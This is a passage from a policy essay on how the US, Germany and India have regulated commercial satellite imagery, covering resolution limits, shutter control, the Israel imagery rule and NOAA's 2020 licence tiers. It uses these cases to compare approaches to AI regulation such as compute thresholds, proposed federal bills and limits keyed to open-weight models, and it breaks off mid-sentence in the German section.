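A licence also brought continuing duties. The company had to keep a year's record of where it had pointed its satellites and let officials see that record. It had to control the satellites from American territory, get approval for changes to them, and give 60 days' notice of any major foreign deal. NOAA inspected each company at least once a year. Some licences had two tiers. The company could sell images up to a certain quality to anyone, but could sell its best only to the US government and customers the government approved.

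The fine for a violation was at most $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a large satellite. The more serious threat was that the government could ask a court to suspend the licence or stop the satellite's operations immediately.

### Shutter control and free speech

Every licence also included shutter control, the government's power to block images of an area. Under the 2000 procedure, the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State had to make the decision personally and name the interest at risk. The Commerce Department immediately passed the order to the company. If the Secretary of Commerce disagreed, the order stayed in force while officials tried to settle the dispute within seven working days. The US government could still buy the restricted images.

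Government departments agreed among themselves to limit any order to the smallest area and shortest period necessary, and to consider milder steps such as delaying the images. But by its own terms, the agreement gave nobody any legal rights, and the NOAA rule denied companies an administrative hearing on such orders.

When NOAA proposed its rules in 1997, some commenters objected that shutter control was a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it is published. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Some commenters wanted tighter standards for shutter control, and others wanted a judge to approve each order in advance. NOAA replied that the Act required it to protect national security and that the rules struck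 "an appropriate balance", but it did not answer the constitutional argument in detail.

The usual reply is that a licence binds the satellite's operator, not publishers. The government may set conditions for running a satellite, as it does for a radio station, but a newspaper that already has an image needs no licence to print it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty also makes the United States responsible for what its companies do in space, so it has to supervise them somehow.

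This reply works better for an order to stop taking pictures than for an order to stop releasing them. NOAA defines operating a satellite to include distributing its data, and a newspaper cannot print an image that the operator is not allowed to sell. The courts have had little chance to settle the question. In 2001, for example, the US government bought up images of Afghanistan instead of issuing an order.

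### From 3 m to half a metre

In 1994 Lockheed got its licence for 1 m images. Its project became the Ikonos satellite, which Space Imaging launched in September 1999. In May 2000 Space Imaging added 1 m colour images. Customers could see objects more than a metre across in them, according to SpaceNews.

The next change allowed companies to sell images at a resolution of 50 cm, before any commercial satellite could take them. Space Imaging reported a licence for such images, dated 6 December 2000, in a company announcement carried by SpaceNews, *Leading Provider of Visual Earth Information Poised to be the World’s Only*. Commercial cameras at the time managed only about 80 cm, according to Marks (2013), in *Satellite Firms Want Rules Eased for Intel-Quality Images*. The best images on sale in the early 2000s had a resolution of 60 cm, according to Harrison and Strohmeyer (2022). The 50 cm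 limit therefore barely restricted companies until 2008, when GeoEye-1 reached orbit with a resolution of 41 cm.

The 2000 licence also required a 24-hour delay between taking an image and delivering it. Cole (2001), in *Space*, explains that the delay was meant to stop an attacker from using the images to target American forces in near real time. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, reported that the delay would apply to Space Imaging's next satellite, then due in 2004, but not to Ikonos.

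| Decision | Sharpest black-and-white image for ordinary customers | Company that asked | Time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | 3 m | WorldView | under 3 months |
| 1994 | 1 m | Lockheed | at least 9 months |
| December 2000 | 0.5 m, after 24 hours | Space Imaging | not reported |
| June 2014 | 0.25 m | DigitalGlobe | 13 months |

The George W. Bush administration replaced Directive 23 with a new policy in April 2003, according to the White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003), but the half-metre limit lasted another eleven years. Once satellites could take sharper images than the limit allowed, companies had to blur them before selling them to anyone except certain American defence and intelligence agencies. Breaking Defense's *DNI Recommends Higher Resolution Imagery To White House* (2014) reports that the American company DigitalGlobe blurred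 the pictures it supplied to Australia during the search for Malaysia Airlines flight 370.

### The decision of 2014

DigitalGlobe asked NOAA in May 2013 for permission to sell 0.25 m images. It had just bought its only large American rival, GeoEye, and was about to launch WorldView-3, which could take 0.31 m images. The company's founder, Walter Scott, told Marks that mapping companies such as Esri and Google would buy the sharper images. About 35 per cent of DigitalGlobe's revenue came from one contract with a US intelligence agency, and Scott argued that more customers would bring down the price the government paid.

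DigitalGlobe's Scott also responded to worries about privacy, saying that people looked like blobs even at 20 cm. Aerial images with pixels of a centimetre or two were already on sale, and the satellite limit did not cover them. When Marks called the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other privacy groups, none had taken a position against the change, though they said they had not studied it closely.

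The Commerce, State, Defense and Treasury departments all reviewed the request, according to SpaceNews. The turning point came in April 2014, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, recommended a looser limit to the White House. He told a conference that the intelligence agencies had reached a consensus in favour, Defense Media Network reports. The agencies backing the request had the most secrets to protect, but they were also customers of the company that made it.

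DigitalGlobe received approval in June. It could immediately sell the best images from its existing satellites, at 0.41 m from GeoEye-1 and 0.46 m from WorldView-2, according to *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*. It had to wait until six months after WorldView-3 became operational to sell that satellite's sharper images. Clark (2014) reports in *DigitalGlobe cleared to sell sharpest images to all buyers* that the new limit for colour images was 1 m.

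DigitalGlobe said it needed the change to compete with foreign suppliers, but in 2014 none of its main rivals sold sharper images. The French Pléiades satellites had a true resolution of 70 cm, Clark notes, and their operator, Airbus, used software to produce images with 50 cm pixels. The company based its case on satellites that other countries had announced, such as India's Cartosat-3, which had a planned resolution of 25 cm but didn't launch until November 2019. American officials therefore acted before foreign competitors had caught up.

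### Security and lost sales

The security argument for a limit was strongest in the 1990s. Williamson reports officials' fear that a hostile country could combine promptly delivered 1 m images with satellite navigation to aim cruise missiles at particular buildings. Such images would also help an army plan attacks and make up-to-date battle maps. But some analysts argued that images could calm a conflict if all sides could buy them. Officials eventually decided that the civilian benefits outweighed the risk, partly because they could control a satellite only if an American company ran it. If strict limits had driven customers to foreign suppliers, the United States would have lost both the sales and that control.

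By 2014 the resolution limit protected less. A half-metre image already shows where a runway or missile site is, and sharpening it to 0.25 m mainly helps an analyst identify smaller objects. A car measuring 4.5 m by 1.8 m covers about 8 pixels at 1 m, 32 at 0.5 m and 130 at 0.25 m. The extra detail could help someone tell one kind of military vehicle from another, but it adds little to the danger that worried officials in 1994.

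Williamson also thought the debate gave too much weight to resolution. Resolution limits did nothing about what coarser images could show. Satellites that record several wavelengths can pick out camouflage or unusual heat even when their pixels are large, and SPOT's 10 m images clearly showed bomb damage to bridges in Baghdad during the Gulf War.

Companies argued that slow and unpredictable decisions lost them business. A satellite takes years to build, and investors have to pay for it before anyone knows which images the company may sell. O'Connell and colleagues agreed that slow, secretive policymaking made planning harder and could put off investors, especially foreign ones. Still, Commerce had granted 17 licences to nearly a dozen companies by late 2000. The researchers concluded that competition, technical failure and weak business plans threatened the companies more than regulation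 did.

There is little evidence that the resolution limits reduced sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Consumers of U.S. Commercial Electro-Optical (EO) Satellite Imagery* (2013) surveyed 98 companies, universities and other organisations that used satellite images or supported the industry. Several blamed government restrictions for significant losses, but the published comments about sales already lost or blocked concern arms-export rules, which covered satellites and related technology. In the comments about resolution, respondents predicted that a looser limit would bring in more business. Respondents' sales related to satellite images rose 74 per cent between 2008 and 2012, to $1.2 billion a year, while the half-metre limit was in force. They might have sold more without the limit, but the survey cannot show how much more.

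The stronger evidence of harm may come from radar. Armies cannot hide from radar in cloud or darkness. NOAA had begun licensing radar satellites by 2000, but it could restrict their angle of view, location accuracy, delivery speed and access to the raw signal, as well as their resolution. In June 2007 Germany and Italy each launched a radar satellite that could take images at about 1 m. The first American commercial radar satellite, a test craft built by Capella Space, did not reach orbit until December 2018. Tight licences may have contributed to the gap, but European governments also paid for much of their countries' radar programmes, and American companies had no comparable support.

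### Compute thresholds and three AI bills

Regulators chose resolution partly because anyone can measure it, while danger is much harder to measure. AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for the same reason. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

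A developer that crosses one of these compute thresholds may still release its model but takes on extra duties, whereas the resolution limit barred DigitalGlobe from selling images sharper than half a metre to ordinary customers. Setting a compute threshold too low therefore mostly creates extra paperwork, so regulators can be more cautious with it than they could with a ban.

Compute is also a worse measure of danger than resolution, because it describes what went into a model rather than what the customer receives. A half-metre image shows about as much today as it did in 2000. But as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually applies to fewer of the models it was meant to cover. Williamson's point about coarse images applies here too, because a smaller model trained for a particular task may be more dangerous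 than a large general one.

Both laws allow for this. The European Commission can change the EU threshold and designate models below it as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not. SB 53 requires a California agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and send the legislature recommended changes. The half-metre limit had no scheduled review, and it stayed in place for nearly six years after satellites could take sharper images.

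Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None was law as of 4 December. All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for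 18 months.

The MONITOR Act is closest to the 1992 licence, because a company would need the government's permission before offering its product. The SAFE AI Act resembles the inspections that came with a satellite licence, but evaluators working inside a company would see much more than an inspector who visits once a year.

An approval rule for AI would probably revive the free-speech dispute, especially over open weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers is an operator much like DigitalGlobe. A developer that releases weights for anyone to download looks more like a publisher, so the government could not rely on the same reply.

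Putting an AI regulator in the Commerce Department would also repeat an arrangement that caused trouble with satellites. O'Connell and colleagues found that the department had to both promote and regulate the imaging industry, with few staff and little money for either. Defense and State had the final say on many licence conditions, short of an appeal to the president. If an AI bill names Commerce as the regulator but does not say who decides when the security agencies object, developers could be left waiting while departments argue, as satellite companies were in 1993.

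Delay would hurt an AI developer more than a satellite company. A satellite can earn money for years, so DigitalGlobe could wait 13 months for an answer and still sell its sharper images for most of WorldView-3's life. A frontier model may lose its lead within months. Under the MONITOR Act, the length of the review and what happens when the regulator misses its deadline could matter as much as the standard for approval.

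## Limits tied to foreign supply: the Israel rule and the 2020 licence tiers

DigitalGlobe had to ask for a looser resolution limit and then wait 13 months for an answer. Two other American rules are meant to loosen whenever foreign suppliers catch up, even if no company asks. A 1996 rule limits images of Israel, and a 2020 rule sorts private imaging satellites into three tiers. Officials took about eight years to loosen the Israel limit after foreign companies began selling sharper images than it allowed. The tiers have changed faster because NOAA keeps a running list of what foreign companies sell.

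### A separate limit for Israel

The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, named after Senators Jon Kyl and Jeff Bingaman, is a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1997. It allows federal agencies to license images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than images of Israel already available from commercial sources. The same limit applies when the government wants to declassify old spy-satellite images of Israel.

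*Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, by the Oxford archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley, traces the law to several years of friction between Israel and the Clinton administration. In 1994 the American company Eyeglass announced plans for a ground station in Riyadh, which would have given the Saudi authorities sharp images of the whole Middle East. After months of Israeli lobbying and letters from members of Congress, Eyeglass promised that its satellites would not cover Israel. In February 1995 President Clinton declassified more than 860,000 spy-satellite pictures from the 1960s and early 1970s. The Israeli newspaper Yediot Aharonot printed one of them, a 1971 picture of the Dimona nuclear reactor, on its front page on 25 June 1996. Kyl introduced the amendment in the Senate the next day.

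Congress let officials decide how detailed images of Israel could be. In November 1996 NOAA said that 1 m would be acceptable, because it considered Russia's 2 m film as good as a 1 m digital image. In July 1998 the State and Commerce departments overruled NOAA and set the limit at 2 m, because they found no reliable foreign source of 1 m images. When the Ikonos satellite began work a year later, its owner could sell 0.82 m images of everywhere except Israel. Those images had about six times as many pixels for the same area as the 2 m images allowed for Israel.

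The law names only Israel, but in practice the limit also covered the West Bank, Gaza and the Golan Heights. Zerbini and Fradley attribute the inclusion of the West Bank and Gaza to the fact that no American government had recognised a Palestinian state. The limit never applied to foreign satellite operators. Brothers (2020), a NOAA official, explained to the agency's advisory committee in *Kyl-Bingaman Update* that it also did not apply to American companies that resell foreign images, because resellers do not need a satellite licence.

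### How foreign sellers passed the limit

France's first Pléiades satellite reached orbit in December 2011 and the second a year later. They take images at 0.7 m, which software resamples to 0.5 m, and by 2017 they had covered all of Israel and the Palestinian territories. South Korea's Kompsat-3A followed in March 2015 with images at 0.55 m, resampled to 0.4 m. At first, its archive covered only 6 per cent of Israel and 16 per cent of the Palestinian territories.

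| Date | Sharpest foreign images of Israel on sale | American limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2 m | 2 m |
| 2012 | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| 2015 | 0.4 m, for part of the area | 2 m |
| July 2020 | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| from 2021 | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |

NOAA should have noticed changes in foreign supply, because it had promised in its 2006 regulations to review that supply at least once a year and publish the findings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Zerbini and Fradley found no published findings, only a brief mention of a 2007 review that had changed nothing.

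Meanwhile, many people in the trade had come to believe that nobody could sell sharp images of Israel. In early 2017 the two archaeologists tried to buy some from American resellers. One refused to sell them Pléiades images, then agreed after unspecified checks. Another insisted it could not sell Pléiades images of the area sharper than 2 m, but offered Kompsat-3A images of the same places at 0.4 m.

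### What it cost archaeologists and human-rights monitors

Zerbini and Fradley worked for EAMENA, a project that uses satellite images to record endangered archaeological sites across the Middle East and North Africa. It relies mostly on free services such as Google Earth. These typically offered images of Jordan or Tunisia at a resolution of about 0.5 m, but images of the West Bank were limited to about 2 m. A looter's pit 2 m across covers 16 pixels at 0.5 m resolution and one pixel at 2 m. The archaeologists show a Palestinian site in two images from 2013. The pits are plain in the French image but invisible in the American one, which was taken three months earlier and blurred for sale.

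At 2 m, they could still see new buildings and expanding farmland, but they could not find small sites or watch for looting, which was much of the project's purpose. They also think the limit is the most likely reason Human Rights Watch could not use sharp images of Gaza in its reports, though the evidence for this is thinner because it comes from a magazine article. After 2012, monitors who knew about the French images and could pay for them could get around the limit. The United Nations satellite centre, for example, used Pléiades images to assess damage in Gaza in 2014.

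As a substitute for American images, foreign ones were less useful to researchers than to anyone planning an attack. An attacker needs to know what a place looks like now, and from 2012 could order a current image from a French company. An archaeologist also needs to know what the place looked like ten years ago, but the Pléiades archive began only in 2012, and American companies could release their older images only in blurred form. At least a hundred Cold War spy pictures of Israel also stayed secret because of the amendment's second paragraph. In its last eight years, then, the 2 m limit mostly affected people who used free or old images.

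### Two reviews with opposite answers

The archaeologists took two weeks in March 2017 to collect their evidence (Fradley, 2020, *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*). They wrote to NOAA and got no reply, but the minutes of an advisory committee meeting that August showed officials knew about the foreign images and planned a review. The journal *Space Policy* published the archaeologists' paper in early 2018.

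That October, NOAA decided to keep the 2 m limit. NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018) accepted that foreign companies were taking sharper images of Israel, but said they sold very few. Customers had to apply for the images, and the terms of sale often barred buyers from passing them on.

EAMENA's *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza* blames NOAA's method. It reports that NOAA anonymously asked image retailers in the United States what they could supply. Retailers who thought the limit applied to them offered nothing sharper than 2 m, and NOAA took this as evidence that nothing sharper was on the market. This account is second-hand, but it fits what happened when Zerbini and Fradley looked for imagery to buy.

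For the 2020 review, Brothers reported that NOAA had contacted 16 operators and resellers. Five sold images of Israel sharper than 2 m, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. NOAA obtained 12 sample images and analysed the resolution of each twice. The sharpest was a 0.4 m product. The Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) then moved the limit from 2 m to 0.4 m for both archived and new images.

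The new answer probably came more from better checking than from a change in the market. The notice mentions a growing number of foreign satellites, but Kompsat-3A had already been in orbit for five years and Pléiades for more than eight. Commerce's standard is also open to interpretation, since it looks for images that are "readily and consistently available", and reasonable people could disagree about whether five sellers out of 16 is enough.

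Foreign imagery soon surpassed the American limit again. Airbus launched its Pléiades Neo satellites in 2021, and EAMENA reports that they take images of Israel and the Palestinian territories at 0.3 m. The American limit was still 0.4 m during the Gaza war that began in 2023, and EAMENA found NOAA unwilling to reconsider it.

Free images of Gaza remained scarce even after the 2020 change. Google Earth had 93 sharp images of the old city of Sana'a, in Yemen, going back to 2004. It had 12 images of Gaza City, of which only four were sharp ones added after the change. Map companies had little reason to keep buying blurred images while the 2 m limit lasted, and they were slow to catch up afterwards.

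### From risk to availability

By 2018 the rest of the licensing system had a similar problem. In 2006, when NOAA last rewrote its rules, there were 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, and foreign companies and governments had launched or planned more than 250 further systems. American radar companies could not take images sharper than 0.5 m, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 m. NOAA pointed out in its new rule, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), that waiting for each foreign advance and then matching it would leave American companies "no better than tied for first place".

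President Trump ordered a review in May 2018. It first led to a draft rule, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2019), which sorted satellites by the danger they posed. A satellite no more capable than Landsat, with pixels of 15 m in black and white or 30 m in colour, would count as low-risk. NOAA estimated that about 40 per cent of existing licence holders would qualify, most of them universities. Other satellites would generally count as high-risk and face stricter conditions. NOAA would reconsider the dividing lines at least every two years, and each change would need a full public rulemaking.

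NOAA received 27 comments on the draft. Commenters liked that companies would know most of the conditions before applying, but objected that nearly every commercial satellite would fall into the high-risk group. The dividing lines also risked going out of date between revisions, as the 2 m limit for Israel had.

NOAA dropped risk as the basis for sorting satellites and adopted a proposal from its advisory committee and several commenters. The final rule, in force since July 2020, sorts each satellite by whether customers can already get equivalent data, and from whom.

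| Tier | Who already supplies equivalent data | Main conditions | Licences in September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least one source outside American licensing, such as a foreign company | nine standard conditions | 61 |
| 2 | only companies with American licences | the same, plus shutter control and limits on photographing other spacecraft | 6 |
| 3 | nobody | the same as Tier 2, plus temporary conditions if needed | 24 |

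The nine standard conditions include the Israel limit, but most are routine. For example, a company must report launches and serious faults within seven days and admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice. Tier 1 companies do not have to obey shutter control orders, because a foreign company could go on selling the same images. An order can work in Tier 2 because the United States controls every supplier of those images in the world.

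Much depends on how the rules define their terms. The current text, eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), defines data as "available" if someone other than a government can readily and consistently obtain them. This includes free data, such as Europe's Sentinel images. Two sets of data are "substantially the same" if one is a market substitute for the other, taking into account resolution, wavelengths, how often the satellite returns and several other features. NOAA judges a satellite by what it can do, even if the owner doesn't plan to use its full capability.

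The process is also faster and more predictable than the old one. Commerce has seven days to choose a tier and 60 days, half the previous limit, to decide on the licence. If it misses the deadline, the company can demand a decision within three days. Commerce can now refuse a licence only if it has specific, credible evidence that the company will break the rules, and no longer because of what a satellite can do. The Defense and State departments can still dispute the choice of tier.

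### Temporary limits on new abilities

The temporary conditions in Tier 3 are the most original part of the rule. When a company proposes something nobody else offers, the Defense and State departments have 21 days to say whether they need extra restrictions. Commerce is then supposed to write the least restrictive version that will work. It considers whether the danger is specific and compelling, whether the restriction would be effective, and whether the government could protect itself another way. But it must accept the requesting department's findings on those questions unless it takes the dispute to higher officials.

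A temporary condition lasts up to a year from when the government first gets data good enough to judge the new system. Commerce can extend it twice, by up to a year each time. After three years it ends unless the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally asks for more time.

NOAA reasons that new abilities will eventually spread abroad, whatever the United States does. A restriction on the first supplier can give the government time to prepare, for instance by changing how it hides equipment from a new kind of radar. The older permanent conditions put the burden of protecting secrets on the companies, while the 2020 rule moves most of that burden to the agencies that have the secrets.

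The first of these conditions reached the three-year limit on 19 July 2023. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* reports that NOAA removed 39 of them, including all those on X-band radar, a common type. NOAA also cut back limits on certain ways of taking images to less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface. The Secretary of Defense asked to keep a few conditions and must justify them again each year.

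For example, a company called Umbra had radar satellites that could take images at a resolution of about 16 cm. According to Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing*, Umbra had not been allowed to sell these images, and if an image's resolution was finer than 25 cm, it could sell the detailed data behind it only to the US government. Radar resolution varies with the satellite's angle to the ground, so some images came out slightly too sharp to sell, and Umbra had to keep their data separate from the rest.

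Most of the restrictions ended on schedule, so in that sense the time limit worked. It is less clear whether agencies used the three years to prepare, because NOAA did not say what protective measures they had adopted. A deadline cannot show whether a restriction was useful, but it does mean that officials must justify keeping the restriction past it. No official had to justify keeping the 2 m limit on Israel, which lasted 22 years.

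### How NOAA updates the tiers

NOAA publishes a list of the best data available from foreign sources, with a separate threshold for each kind of sensor. In *Tier Categorization*, the Office of Space Commerce promises to update the list at least every quarter and invites companies to send evidence of what others are selling. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (September 2021) lists foreign resolution thresholds of 0.4 m for black-and-white images, 0.9 m for video and 10 m for hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of colour. The best American satellites took black-and-white images at 0.25 m.

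India's Cartosat-3 could match that, but NOAA left it out because access to its data was "very constrained". DigitalGlobe had cited Cartosat-3, among other satellites, when it asked for a looser limit in 2013. Under the later test, Cartosat-3 would not have counted even after it was in orbit.

The next list, NOAA (2022), lowered the black-and-white threshold to 0.3 m. An American satellite with 0.35 m pixels would have been in Tier 2 in September and, if its other features also had a foreign match, in Tier 1 a few months later, when the government would have lost shutter control over it. The Israel limit stayed at 0.4 m, although the same office manages both rules. The two tests differ slightly because the Israel rule requires images of Israel itself to be on sale, but EAMENA says such images were being taken.

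A satellite can move to a less restricted tier without its owner asking, but it can move to a stricter one only if the owner requests a change to its licence. If the one foreign competitor in a market goes bankrupt, American companies already in Tier 1 stay there. This protects investors from sudden new restrictions, but it also means the government can permanently lose shutter control because of a foreign supplier that lasted only a year or two.

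By September 2021, two-thirds of licences were in Tier 1 and so not subject to shutter control. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024), officials had talked in 2020 of having as many Tier 2 licences as possible, presumably because American companies would then lead the market while the government could still stop them in an emergency. Only six of 91 licences were in Tier 2.

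The tier rules had not changed by August 2026. The government has proposed a new certificate for unusual space activities, but it excludes imaging satellites because they already have their own rules (Holland & Knight, 2026). Congress may make a larger change. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that covers commercial images, among much else (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* quotes the committee's summary, which refers to blocking the release of "sensitive imagery that could harm national security". Blocking images on that basis would bring back the risk test that NOAA gave up in 2020. In the months before the committee approved the bill, some companies had voluntarily withheld images of the war in the Middle East.

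### When a limit outlasts its use

It matters to end a limit on time, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a limit prevents 10 units of harm a month but causes 2 units of harm to honest users. After six months a substitute appears, and the limit no longer prevents any harm but still causes honest users 2 units a month.

| Months in force | Harm prevented | Cost to honest users | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
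| 6 | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| 12 | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 36 | 60 | 72 | −12 |

If officials lift the limit at six months, the gain is 48 units, but keeping it for another 24 months would erase that gain. With a review every three months, officials would waste at most 6 units before noticing the substitute, compared with 192 if they took eight years.

The numbers are only an illustration, not proof that the Israel limit did more harm than good. With these figures, the gain from a limit disappears only after it has been useless for four times as long as it was useful. The 2 m limit was useful for about 12 years, from Ikonos to Pléiades, so it could have stayed for nearly 50 more. But nobody has measured how much harm it prevented, and its drawbacks grew as images of everywhere else got sharper.

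The example also assumes that the substitute is perfect. If it is instead expensive or hard to find, and the limit still prevents 3 units of harm a month, that benefit outweighs the limit's burden of 2. NOAA's 2018 decision makes more sense if foreign images were an imperfect substitute. They were available, but customers had to apply for them, which may have deterred some people with bad intentions. If this was NOAA's reasoning, it needed to weigh that benefit against the burden on researchers, which its notice does not mention.

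### The gap between open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is the closest AI equivalent to a foreign satellite. Once its weights are published, limits on equally capable hosted models lose most of their effect. How long such limits stay useful therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), used test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis to compare them with the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. In cybersecurity, where misuse is a greater worry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) put the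 gap at six to seven months.

These gaps are much shorter than the ones satellite regulators had. Foreign companies took more than 12 years after Ikonos to sell images of Israel that were clearly better than 2 m. If an AI regulator copied the Tier 3 conditions and restricted a new hacking ability for three years, open-weight models would probably have matched it for most of that time. On the figures in the example, the restriction would cost more than it saved. But the satellite rule also ends temporary conditions as soon as a foreign supplier catches up, and an AI rule would need that provision more than the satellite rule does.

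The difference between the two estimates is a reason to measure each ability separately, as NOAA does for each kind of sensor. A regulator that relied on the general three-month gap would lift a limit on hacking abilities several months too early. The estimates depend on test scores, and a model that scores as well as another may still be worse at a long, complicated attack. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that companies keep in-house, which may be further ahead.

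A six-month delay helps only if people use it, for instance to repair software before attackers have a similar model. The same reasoning applied in Tier 3, where the government was supposed to use the time to protect itself.

### The weights rule of January 2025

The US government has already written a test of this kind for AI. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule mostly about chips. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover published weights, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

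The exemption resembles the Israel rule, because in both cases the limit depends on what is already available. But under the satellite tiers, a second American supplier only moves a system from Tier 3 to Tier 2, where the government keeps control, whereas under the weights rule an American company could have loosened the limit for everyone by publishing a strong model. This makes sense, since the government cannot recall a downloaded file, wherever it came from. It would also have given each developer some power over the rules for its competitors.

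The exemption for weaker models was never really tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries that the rule put in a second tier. It did not object to the exemption, but withdrawing the rule meant that the government never had to decide when one model was less powerful than another. That might have been as hard as deciding whether images of Israel were "readily and consistently available".

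### Does the least careful supplier set the standard?

An obvious objection to this kind of test is that it rewards carelessness. If one company releases a dangerous product, the government stops restricting everyone else's, so over time the supplier least concerned about the consequences would determine what the rules allow.

This is partly true, but a careless release has already done much of the damage, and restricting careful companies does not undo it. After 2012, American images of Israel stayed blurred even though sharper French ones were available. The limit sent customers to Airbus and left researchers with worse pictures. A strict rule can even encourage foreign suppliers. NOAA admitted in 2020 that its restrictions had arguably led some operators to set up abroad.

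The objection is stronger when the substitute is not equal. NOAA compares satellites by whether customers would accept one in place of another, and it says plainly that this is different from whether they are equally dangerous. Using the same test for AI could be a serious mistake. An open-weight model might match a hosted one on general tests but be much worse at helping with a biological weapon, or it might need computers that few people can afford. A regulator that lifted a limit on the hosted model because the general scores matched would then add real danger. It should instead assess marginal risk, by testing whether the open model, with its safeguards removed, gives a malicious user about the same help at about the same cost.

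The test should also be used only to decide whether to withhold a product. A satellite company in Tier 1 still has to report to NOAA and admit inspectors. Similarly, an AI developer could still be required to test its models, watch for misuse and report serious incidents after an open-weight rival had caught up. Those duties can still help when a ban would not. For example, detecting an attack in progress on a hosted service does some good even if the attacker could have used another model, because many attackers will not bother to switch.

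A developer about to publish the strongest open-weight model in the world cannot say that an equivalent is already available, so under this test a government would have good reason to restrict the release. But a government can restrict only developers within its reach, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. President Clinton's 1994 directive foresaw talks between countries that supply satellites, and similar talks on AI would have to include China. Without an agreement, an American limit on general abilities would delay access to them by about three months at the current gap.

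## Screening each order: Germany and India

The United States sorts satellites into tiers by what they can do. Germany and India have also judged individual orders, so one customer could get an image at once while another had to wait for an official to approve the same image. Germany's system dates from 2007 and still applies. India's dates from 2001, and the government has loosened it in steps since.

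### Why Germany wrote its law

In June 2007 Germany launched TerraSAR-X, a radar satellite whose images matched what only military and intelligence satellites had produced before. It was also a business venture, and Astrium, the industrial partner of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), had to build a successor with its profits from image sales. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Schutz vor Gefährdung der Sicherheit*, Schmidt-Tedd and Papperitz (2007), who both worked for DLR, told a parliamentary committee that the business depended on fast delivery.

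The economics ministry (BMWi) explained the security worries in a background paper, *Nationale Datensicherheitspolitik für raumgestützte Erdfernerkundungssysteme* (2008). Images could endanger German soldiers abroad or large groups of refugees, and other countries might blame Germany if an army or a terrorist group used its data. The United States also wanted binding rules. Nearly all advanced satellites, including the German ones, contained American parts that needed export licences, and the DLR officials thought the promise of a law had helped TerraSAR-X get them.

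The ministry expected about 100 orders a day, too many for officials to examine each one without delaying sales. It therefore has the seller put every order through a fixed test. Officials see an order only if it fails the test and the seller still wants to fill it.

### What the Act covers

The *Satellitendatensicherheitsgesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2007) applies to satellites that Germans or companies based in Germany operate, and to any satellite commanded from German soil. It exempts military and intelligence satellites if their data stay secret. It covers only "high-grade" systems, which for most cameras means a resolution of 2.5 m or finer. The limit is 3 m for radar, 5 m for thermal infrared, and 10 m for sensors that record more than 49 wavelength bands. Planet's Dove satellites, which have a resolution of 3 to 4 m, would fall outside the Act.

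The satellite's operator and the seller of its data each need a licence. They must encrypt the data by a method the federal information security office has approved, and staff with access to the data must pass a security check. Sellers keep records of every order for at least five years and have to show them to inspectors.

### The sensitivity check

Before each sale, the seller must verify the customer's identity and ask who else will handle the data and where those people live. It then applies the test in the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie's *Verordnung zum Satellitendatensicherheitsgesetz* (2008), an ordinance last amended in October 2023. Orders from Germany's own military and intelligence agencies pass automatically. Any other order is "sensitive" if at least one of these conditions applies:

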